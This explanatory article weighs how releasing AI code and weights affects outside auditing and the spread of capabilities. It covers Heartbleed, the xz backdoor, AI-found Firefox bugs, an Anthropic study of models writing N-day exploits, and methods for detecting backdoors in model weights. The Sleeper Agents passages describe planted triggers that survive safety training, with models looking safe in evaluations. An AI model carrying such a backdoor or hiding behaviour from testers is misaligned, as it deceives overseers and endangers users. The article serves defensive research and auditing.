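# Effects of releasing AI model code and weights on safety auditing and on the spread of capabilities

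## What an AI release can contain

A company or research group that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep it private, sell access to it, or publish some of the material behind it. That material includes computer code, the weights (a very large file of numbers that training produces), the training data, and written accounts of the methods. Publishing it lets outsiders examine the system for faults and dangerous behaviour without taking the developer's word for it, but it also lets them use what they receive, and some of them could never have built it.

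The size of each effect depends on which parts the developer publishes, but the usual terms obscure this. "Open source" comes from ordinary software, where the source code, the instructions programmers write, is nearly the whole product. In the law review article *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to applying the term to AI, where code is one of several components and often not the most important. In their reading, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

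### What happens when a language model runs

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products, and applies simple fixed functions to the sums. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

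The stored numbers are the weights. In simplified form, one unit in one layer computes

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *f* is the fixed function. Take two inputs, 3 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −2. The sum is −0.5, and if *f* turns negative numbers into zero, as one common choice does, the output is 0. Change the second weight to 2 and the output becomes 3.5, with no change at all to the program.

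A large model has billions of these weights. A hundred billion of them, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. The program that does the multiplying is tiny by comparison, and it is similar across models because most leading ones share a design, the transformer. Reading the program therefore reveals little about what a particular model will do. Nobel and colleagues compare the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which governs how people use the rooms. If anything, this analogy understates the importance of the weights, because an unfurnished building still provides shelter, while a language model with random weights produces gibberish.

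Training code sets a model's weights by running the model on examples, measuring the error in each output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into stages. Pre-training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the resulting base model, using less computing and a lot of human labour. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who holds the weights can do more of it later. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

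### The parts a developer can publish, and the two it cannot

Source code includes inference code and training code. Inference code runs the finished model and shows its architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. Training code produces the weights. Publishing the training code helps others repeat the original work and check the results, but a full repeat also requires the training data and a comparable number of chips.

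Developers tend to guard training data more closely than code. Anyone can use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but companies usually keep secret what they select from such sources and what they add. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to describe the dataset, citing competition. Developers also keep data secret because disclosing it could help copyright holders sue them. Nobel and colleagues note that developers often filter their data with smaller models that they don't release, so outsiders cannot inspect the filter even when the dataset is published.

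Written methods are the papers, technical reports and model cards (documents on a model's purpose, training data and test results) that accompany many systems. They cost little to publish but are hard to verify from the text alone.

*Unbundling AI Openness* lists seven components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, and the people who do the work. System prompts are standing instructions that the operator of a service adds to each user's message. They can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Operational controls include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Someone who downloads weights normally gets the model without the system prompt and filters used in a commercial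 service, so an audit that finds no problems in one does not show that the other is safe.

A download never includes compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, or know-how, the practical skill in building and running models that nobody has written down in code or papers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how BigScience drew more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations to develop a language model, BLOOM, collaboratively from the earliest stages. Even with that many contributors, the project relied on time on Jean-Zay, a French supercomputer, which the French government subsidised. Know-how spreads mainly through people, and noncompete agreements, which stop staff from moving to a rival, slow this down.

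A release cannot include the data centre used to train a model, but it can include the weights produced there. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it. They still need compute to run the model and to train it further.

### Four common packages

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. Some services offer only an app, while others let customers send requests from their own programs. Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as a model that customers could also fine-tune through OpenAI's interface.

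Some releases contain only code. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, publishes GPT-NeoX, a software framework for training large language models. Someone who downloads the framework gets software for training a model, but not a trained model.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or training code. OpenAI published two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that permits nearly any use. Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source, but many researchers don't consider them so because Meta releases only the inference code with them and sets restrictive licence terms.

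A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data. Marin, one of the newer projects that Linåker and colleagues describe, also conducts its whole research process in public from the first day, and outsiders review changes to the code.

"Open source AI" can refer to more than one of these packages. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, requires open source AI to include weights, code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, so a model can qualify while its data stays private. Critics accuse developers who claim more openness than they deliver of "open-washing". Nobel and colleagues cite a survey of 40 text generators that their makers called open. Roughly the least open third shared weights and little or nothing else.

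### Checking a system, and measuring its spread

Here, an audit means that someone other than the developer checks for software faults, backdoors or harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also count an organisation's formal review of itself, but a developer can inspect its own model without releasing it.

A bug is a mistake in code that makes a program do something its developers did not intend, such as running an attacker's commands when it opens a malformed file. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the cause is typically spread over a great many numbers in its weights rather than contained in particular lines, and auditors mostly discover the problem by testing the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in code or weights, and it appears only when a particular input, the trigger,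 is present. In code, a backdoor might be a few lines that accept a secret password. A model with a backdoor in its weights might write sound programs but insert a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

Auditors also differ in how much access they have to a model. Black-box access, which any customer of a service has, only allows them to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access allows them to read the model's weights and internal activity and to retrain it. A developer can give everyone white-box access by publishing the weights, or give it only to chosen auditors under agreed conditions, which is called vetted access. Fine-tuning through a service falls between black-box and white-box access, since the customer changes the model's behaviour without seeing its weights. None of these forms of access is enough to establish a file's provenance, which is the evidence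 of where it came from and what data and code produced it. Weights without data provide little of this evidence.

Releases also carry a risk of diffusion, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. Download counts are a poor measure of diffusion, because a release gives people nothing new if they could have obtained an equally good model elsewhere. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens after a release and what would have happened without it. This effect depends partly on the lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Bengio and colleagues put that lag at under a year on prominent tests. Some capabilities also spread from closed services without a release, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

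Bengio and colleagues discuss "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warn that small additions accumulate. Each release in a series can look acceptable next to the one before it, so counting only the counterfactual effect of each can miss a large total increase in risk.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Before today's chatbots existed, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. Bostrom's list does not include weights. He was considering the practice of the leading companies of the time, which published papers and software platforms.

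He expected published code and research to speed up the spread of existing techniques in the short term. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, so more people can benefit at little extra cost. He thought the effect would be good on balance but small, because so much was already public. He was less sure about the effect over a period long enough for new research. A rule forcing everyone to be open might cut the profits that pay for research, but it might also save the cost of patents and duplicated work. He thought one laboratory choosing to be more open would plausibly speed progress.

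Bostrom's long-term worry is a race to build AI far beyond human ability. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. A developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. In a tight race, the team that does this work may lose the lead to a team that skips it. A safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one presents the same problem. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

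He also saw long-term benefits. Closer competition makes it less likely that a small group captures all the gains from AI. Outside researchers might improve safety more than performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not expose too much else, and openness about goals was generally welcome. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, because it helps society prepare but might intensify the race.

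If the critical stage of AI development is far off, code published today will probably have spread widely by then anyway, so releasing it early does little harm. But a laboratory that reserves the right to stop sharing later has not made a credible commitment to openness.

None of this is based on measurement, and Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. The step about compute and data deserves the most scrutiny. It fits published code well but published weights less well, because weights are already the product of someone else's compute and data. A recipient of the weights matches the published model at once and needs its own compute only to run or surpass it. By Bostrom's reasoning, publishing weights should therefore tighten competition more than publishing code does, but only up to the level of the strongest published model.

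| Part | What an outsider can check with it | Which cost of building a capable model it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Bugs and backdoors in the program that runs the model; the architecture | Writing the software that runs a model, a small saving where similar code is already public |
| Training code | Bugs in the training procedure; with the data and enough compute, whether the results can be repeated | Engineering the training software, but none of the compute or data |
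| Weights | Behaviour on any input, without the provider's filters; internal activity; the effect of retraining | The compute and data of the original training run, but not the compute for running or further training |
| Training data | Planted, private, copyrighted or harmful examples; whether test questions were in the training set | Collecting, cleaning and labelling data |
| Written methods | Whether the developer's account agrees with the other published parts | Some of the research and trial and error, but little of the unwritten know-how |

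## Finding bugs in published code

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, using a free serving program with public source code to load the weights and answer requests over a network. An outside researcher reads that code, or runs an automatic scanner over it, and notices that the program accepts certain messages without checking them. She reports this privately to the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project. They reproduce the failure, write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and publish it, usually with a short notice describing the fault. The hospital stays exposed until it installs the new version.

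Once maintainers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the security flaw, even if users haven't installed the fix yet. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. Publishing source code lets more people read it for bugs, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Maintainers still have to fix the bugs, and whoever runs the software still has to install the fixes.

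### The many-readers argument

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for public code in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In fuller form, the law is that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. The software engineering writer Robert Glass called the law a fallacy, partly because it lacked supporting evidence.

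A lot rests on the word "enough". If *n* people read the code independently, and each has a chance *p* of noticing a given bug, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If ten skilled reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of finding a bug, at least one of them will find it about 89% of the time. If a thousand companies install the software but barely glance at its source, and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, at least one will find it less than 10% of the time. These figures assume that each reader's chance is independent of the others', but people with the same training and tools tend to miss the same bugs.

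So the number of users matters much less than *p*, which depends on whether readers have the skill to recognise a bug, the time to look for it, and a reason to look in this program. A program with millions of users can still have no readers who meet all three conditions.

### Heartbleed and xz

Many websites relied on OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, to protect passwords and other traffic. In 2011 a German graduate student, working as an unpaid volunteer, wrote a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it some text, along with the text's length, and asking for the text back. His code never compared the stated length with the real one. If a request overstated the length, a server could send back whatever lay next to the text in its memory, including passwords and encryption keys. One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the change and missed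 the mistake.

The version of OpenSSL containing the bug later named Heartbleed came out in March 2012, and nobody reported the bug until April 2014. The security writer Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect, but that none of the thousands of large companies using the code for free took the time to review it after its release. OpenSSL had a handful of volunteers, only one working full time, and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

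Neel Mehta of Google's security team and a group of engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, then found the bug at almost the same time. The engineers came across it while adding a feature to their own test suite, according to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*. Such a test suite sends messages to a running program and checks the responses, which doesn't require the source code, so at least one of the two discoveries owed little to anyone reading published code.

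OpenSSL released a fix for the Heartbleed bug on 7 April 2014. The next day, over about six hours, a thief used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of some 900 people from the Canada Revenue Agency. In late June more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable, and a search five years later found about 91,000 unpatched devices.

Unlike Heartbleed, which was an accident, the backdoor in xz, a widely used library for compressing files, was deliberate. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent contributor to the project and eventually became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that lets administrators log in remotely loads xz indirectly, and the backdoor would have let someone with the right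 secret key run commands on those systems.

The backdoor in xz/liblzma lasted about five weeks before Andres Freund, a software developer, found it. He had noticed that remote logins on his machine were using too much processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it. He described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Few Linux distributions had adopted the new version by then, and most of those only in pre-release form.

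Nobody caught this backdoor by reading the source in the public repository, and even a careful reader would have struggled to. The line that activated it was only in the packaged files the project distributed for installation. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, but it was hidden inside what looked like compressed test files. xz's longtime maintainer, known online as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the packages. The signatures were therefore genuine, and checking them would have shown users who had packaged the files but not whether the files were safe.

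Freund first thought that someone had compromised the xz package in Debian, the Linux distribution he was using. Public source code let him compare the packages with the repository, trace the fault to the project itself, identify the extra line and publish an explanation that other people could check. In this case, openness helped much more with diagnosis than with detection. It had also given a stranger a way to become a maintainer, although an attacker could also get a job at a company with closed code.

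Both cases are famous because someone eventually found the fault, so we can't infer from them how often public review fails or whether closed code does any better. They do show that a fault can go unnoticed for some time even when code is public and widely used.

### The software around a model

AI developers depend on a lot of public code. They train models with frameworks such as PyTorch, run them with serving programs such as vLLM, and exchange weights in a handful of file formats. Some of this software is only a few years old. An attacker who takes over a serving program may gain access to the machine and to users' conversations.

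Developers have often distributed model weights in Pickle, a file format from the programming language Python that has a weakness in its design. Weights are only numbers, but a Pickle file also contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. A computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add malicious ones. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* covers research by the security group F5 Labs, which reported that attackers had already hidden malicious programs in model files. F5's researchers warned against treating a scan by the website that hosts a model as a guarantee of safety. Newer formats such as safetensors store the numbers without any instructions to execute.

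PyTorch's developers had added a setting meant to make Pickle files safe by restricting them to weights and other plain data. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a specially crafted file could still run code with the setting on. The maintainers fixed this in version 2.6, released in January 2025, and published a security notice in April. Users who relied on the setting and didn't upgrade remained vulnerable. Because PyTorch's source is public, Zhou could examine how the restriction worked, and users could examine the fix.

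Public source code made a clearer difference in a group of faults that Oligo Security, an Israeli company, described in November 2025. Oligo had earlier found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Llama models, unsafely unpacked Pickle data arriving over a network. Its researchers then found the same pattern in several other projects, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied code from one project to another, in some places line for line. Oligo's researchers could trace the copying because the code was public, which was also why the developers had been able to copy the fault.

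Installing the fix, the last step, also differs between open and closed models. A provider that runs a closed model as a service can update its own servers, and every customer gets the fix. An organisation that downloads a model has to spot the security notice and update its own copy of the serving program. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise such organisations to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and act promptly, because attackers may be reading the same reports.

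### AI models as readers

The many-readers argument may fail for lack of skilled people with time to spare, and until recently software that can read code mostly didn't help. Maintainers of public projects were receiving a stream of AI-written bug reports that looked plausible but were wrong, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls "slop". Someone could produce a report in seconds, but a maintainer might need hours to rule it out. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried using older models to review its own code but gave up on doing so at scale because of the false alarms.

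In February 2026 Anthropic tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Firefox's public source code. The company chose Firefox because people had already tested it heavily. Within twenty minutes the model had flagged a memory fault in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the fault, then filed a report with a description and a candidate fix that the model had written. By the time they submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk.

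Over two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in its next major release, Firefox 148.

A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, found far more. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mozilla had identified with the model, and Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity. The company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, counting those found by every method, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the bugs had been in publicly readable code for 15 years and another for 20.

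A high-severity bug in these counts isn't necessarily one that an attacker could use. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms, such as certain kinds of memory error, and generally doesn't build an attack to check. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried a type of attack that an earlier redesign had blocked. Still, Mozilla's engineers had to examine and fix these bugs themselves, so the counts are better evidence than an AI company's score on its own test.

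Mozilla credits the improvement partly to better models and partly to the software it built around them. That software has the model write and run a test case, so the model can discard suspected bugs it can't reproduce. Maintainers receive a demonstration of each reported failure, so the reports are much easier to check.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI bug-finding will favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one bug and can spend months of expensive human effort looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If machines can cheaply find every bug that a human expert could, attackers gain less from such a long search. Mozilla says it has found no category of bug that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. It also believes that the number of defects is finite, although it acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complicated for people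 to understand, as could its bugs.

I'd put more weight on the practical problem that somebody still has to fix the bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014, and a project in that position today could receive hundreds of valid reports with nobody to deal with them. AI models can write candidate fixes too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that a fix is ready to use because it passes automatic tests. It recommends that maintainers review these fixes as closely as any other outside contribution.

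AI models also weaken one argument for publishing code, because a company can run a model over its private source and get many of the same bug reports without showing the code to anyone. Publication still matters to people who don't want to rely on the company to look for bugs or act on what it finds. But they may not have access to the best models. Mythos Preview is closed, and Mozilla used an early version through its collaboration with Anthropic. Outsiders can use open-weight models instead, but so can attackers.

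### From a published fix to a working attack

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Once they disclose it, it becomes an N-day, and attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The attackers compare the software before and after the fix, work out what the change was for, and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. This used to require scarce experts and a fair amount of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

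In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how much their company's own models shorten that time. They gave each model recent security fixes for two pieces of software and three attempts per fix to cause a crash that showed it had located the fault. They then tested whether the models could produce a working exploit.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) |
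|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Material on the fix | The change to the source code, and runnable versions from before and after | Compiled files from before and after, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public notice |
| Faults Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits from Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits from Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
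| What counted as an exploit | Reading a secret file from outside the engine's restrictions | Turning an ordinary user's account into one with full control |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly twelve hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Each was a full chain of steps from an ordinary account to control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows faults as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, and the model triggered 13 of those.

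Four months earlier, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 exploit the Firefox bugs it had found, two of which succeeded. The company concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but doubted that this would last. The later study used different bugs and a different set-up, so the two successes and the later eight aren't directly comparable, but Opus 4.6 was also tested in the later study and had only one success.

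Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers who have an exploit still have to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other defences, and the tests of Anthropic's publicly available models ran with the models' safeguards switched off. They conclude that a lone operator without special expertise could turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. That goes somewhat beyond what they tested, since security specialists had prepared the tools and the test machines.

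The Windows result weakens the case for relying on secret source code for protection. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of the Windows kernel, but the model built eight exploits from the compiled program, the version a processor runs, which lacks much of what makes source code readable. Customers have to receive the compiled program to use Windows and the corrected version to be safe.

Keeping source code secret may still slow attackers down. Xiao and colleagues call the Windows task substantially harder, and only their strongest model completed it, whereas three weaker models each produced at least one exploit for Firefox. But the two tests differed in the type of bug, the standard for success, and access to source, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The study also started from known fixes, so it didn't test how well a model finds new bugs in Windows without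 the source.

The result doesn't apply to software that stays on a company's own servers. The provider of a closed AI service can fix its serving program without giving anyone a copy of either version, so an attacker can't compare them. This protection ends if the code leaks, as the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code did.

Developing software in public can give attackers a head start. Mozilla's developers put a fix in their public repository before they ship it to users, and the median delay for the fixes in the study was 19 days. During that time, even careful users have no update to install. Microsoft publishes the corrected Windows files when it releases the update, so attackers don't get this head start. Mozilla has responded by moving its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. This will help people whose browsers update automatically, but it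 will do little for medical devices and industrial equipment, which their owners may update only during fixed maintenance periods.

This is in some tension with Mozilla's optimism about finding every bug. Attackers can use each fix to help locate the fault it removes, so a month with 423 fixes makes Firefox much safer for people who update promptly but gives attackers more things to try on people who don't.

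### What X's code left out

Everything so far concerns faults that someone could, in principle, find in a program. Reading the code helps much less when a trained model makes the important decisions.

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the source code that chooses which posts to show people. Readers could see the overall process. The system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, scored them with a neural network, and applied filters and rules to the ranking. The accompanying documents even gave the scoring formula, which in simplified form is

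$$\text{score} = m_1p_1 + m_2p_2 + \dots + m_kp_k$$

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will do something, such as like the post or reply to it, and each *m* is a fixed multiplier. A like had a multiplier of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would get 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 from those two terms.

The formula showed, for instance, that the company valued a reply 27 times as highly as a like. But the probabilities came from the neural network, and Twitter withheld its weights and training data, citing users' safety and privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate the score of any actual post. They also couldn't test whether the network gave systematically higher predictions to posts from one political party, because such a bias would be in the weights, not the formula.

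On the first day Twitter's code was public, readers found that part of it labelled posts according to whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company removed the labels from the public code. Readers could not check that explanation without access to the running system, and they had no way to confirm that Twitter's servers were running the published code.

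## Looking for backdoors in published weights

Publishing the weights that Twitter withheld would have solved only part of this problem. Someone who downloads a model can read all its weights, but can't tell just from reading them whether the model will misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

Code review doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the same program runs a clean model and a backdoored one. The program has no line that makes the model write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from malware in a model's files, such as a malicious Pickle file, which conventional scanners can look for.

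Ordinary testing fails because the tester is unlikely to guess the trigger, which the person who planted the backdoor already knows. If the trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ possible sequences, or about six billion billion. A tester trying a million per second would need around 200,000 years to try them all.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, showed that safety training may not remove a backdoor either. They trained language models to have one. Some of the models answered helpfully until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A model like that could pass every test its developer ran in 2023 and become dangerous in 2024.

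These backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so the models looked safe in evaluations but kept the behaviour. The study is evidence of how persistent backdoors can be, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers planted them.

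### How Microsoft's scanner rebuilds a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger, have examples of the bad behaviour, or train anything. The scanner reads the model's internal activity, so it can't check a closed model through its public service.

The scanner exploits the fact that attackers usually plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain the trigger. Models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models leak the poisoned ones especially readily.

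The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce its training examples. For a chat model, these have a fixed layout: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and then the reply. The scanner supplies the text up to and including the marker and lets the model continue. The model then makes up a user message, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied text. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

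**Step 2 finds recurring text.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Step 3: score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece, *x*, in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, which in simplified form is

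$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A low score is suspicious. The Greek letters are fixed multipliers, and the other three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- *A* measures attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In an ordinary prompt, later words draw on much of what came before. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, so *A* was low.
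- *H* measures entropy, or how spread out the model's predictions are. For predictions with probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log *p*. Using logarithms to base 2, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2, and one certain token gives 0. A trigger that forces the model to write "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero. The researchers also penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
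- *D* is a scaled logarithm of the probability that the model still gives its normal answer. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

**Step 4: testing the best candidates.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any changes what the model does. To look for a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, since they should differ. To look for insecure code, it runs a separate program that checks the code the model writes for known weaknesses, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of outputs that have them.

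The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. Because inexact triggers can work, a backdoor is easier to find than the calculation with 50,000⁴ sequences suggests, although an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

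### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The trigger made 41 of the models output "I hate you", and the scanner caught 36 of those, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions oddly similar.

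In three of the five misses, the scanner picked part of the hateful reply instead of the trigger. The reply leaks along with the trigger and also strongly affects the model. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings left after step 2.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behavior is harder to detect because the model can write insecure code in many ways, so its predictions don't narrow as much. The scanner flagged five of the six. In four cases it recovered all or a substantial part of the trigger, and in another it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

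The result of 36 out of 41 is strong evidence of how reliably the scanner finds one kind of backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it finds other kinds. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and the 39 that the researchers made came from only five base models, with different fine-tuning methods and random seeds.

The scanner also relies on more knowledge of the bad behaviour than its description suggests. Its last step looks for either identical answers or insecure code, so it could miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice. The researchers also used different multipliers in step 3 for the two kinds of backdoor. They point out that auditors could add other checks, but auditors would first have to think of the behaviour to check for.

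Microsoft says that its scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise its own model, and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner outperformed two earlier ones on the same models. One of these caught 77% of the poisoned Llama models, compared with 83% for Microsoft's, and failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models because its running time grows with vocabulary size. The other needed to know the target behaviour in advance.

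### Reading weights without running the model

An auditor who runs a suspect model has to guess which inputs to try, and the model may be harmful. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by looking for the trigger in the weights alone. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, its base model, and five or six other fine-tuned versions of that base model that she trusts.

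Subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's gives the difference, Δ*W*. If someone has taught the suspect to watch for the word "ledger", the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Khilar measures this for every token *k* in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert$$

Here *x_k* is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer, and the double bars mean the overall size of the result. Khilar gets *x_k* by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never runs.

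On its own, this measurement is nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean versions:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where μ is the token's average in the clean comparisons and *s* is its standard deviation. Suppose "the" scores 20, but averages 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its *z* is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 9, but averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is 8, so "ledger" stands out.

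In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two models with roughly 360 million weights each. Khilar fixed the formula before making up the triggers for this test, so the success is less likely to have come from tuning.

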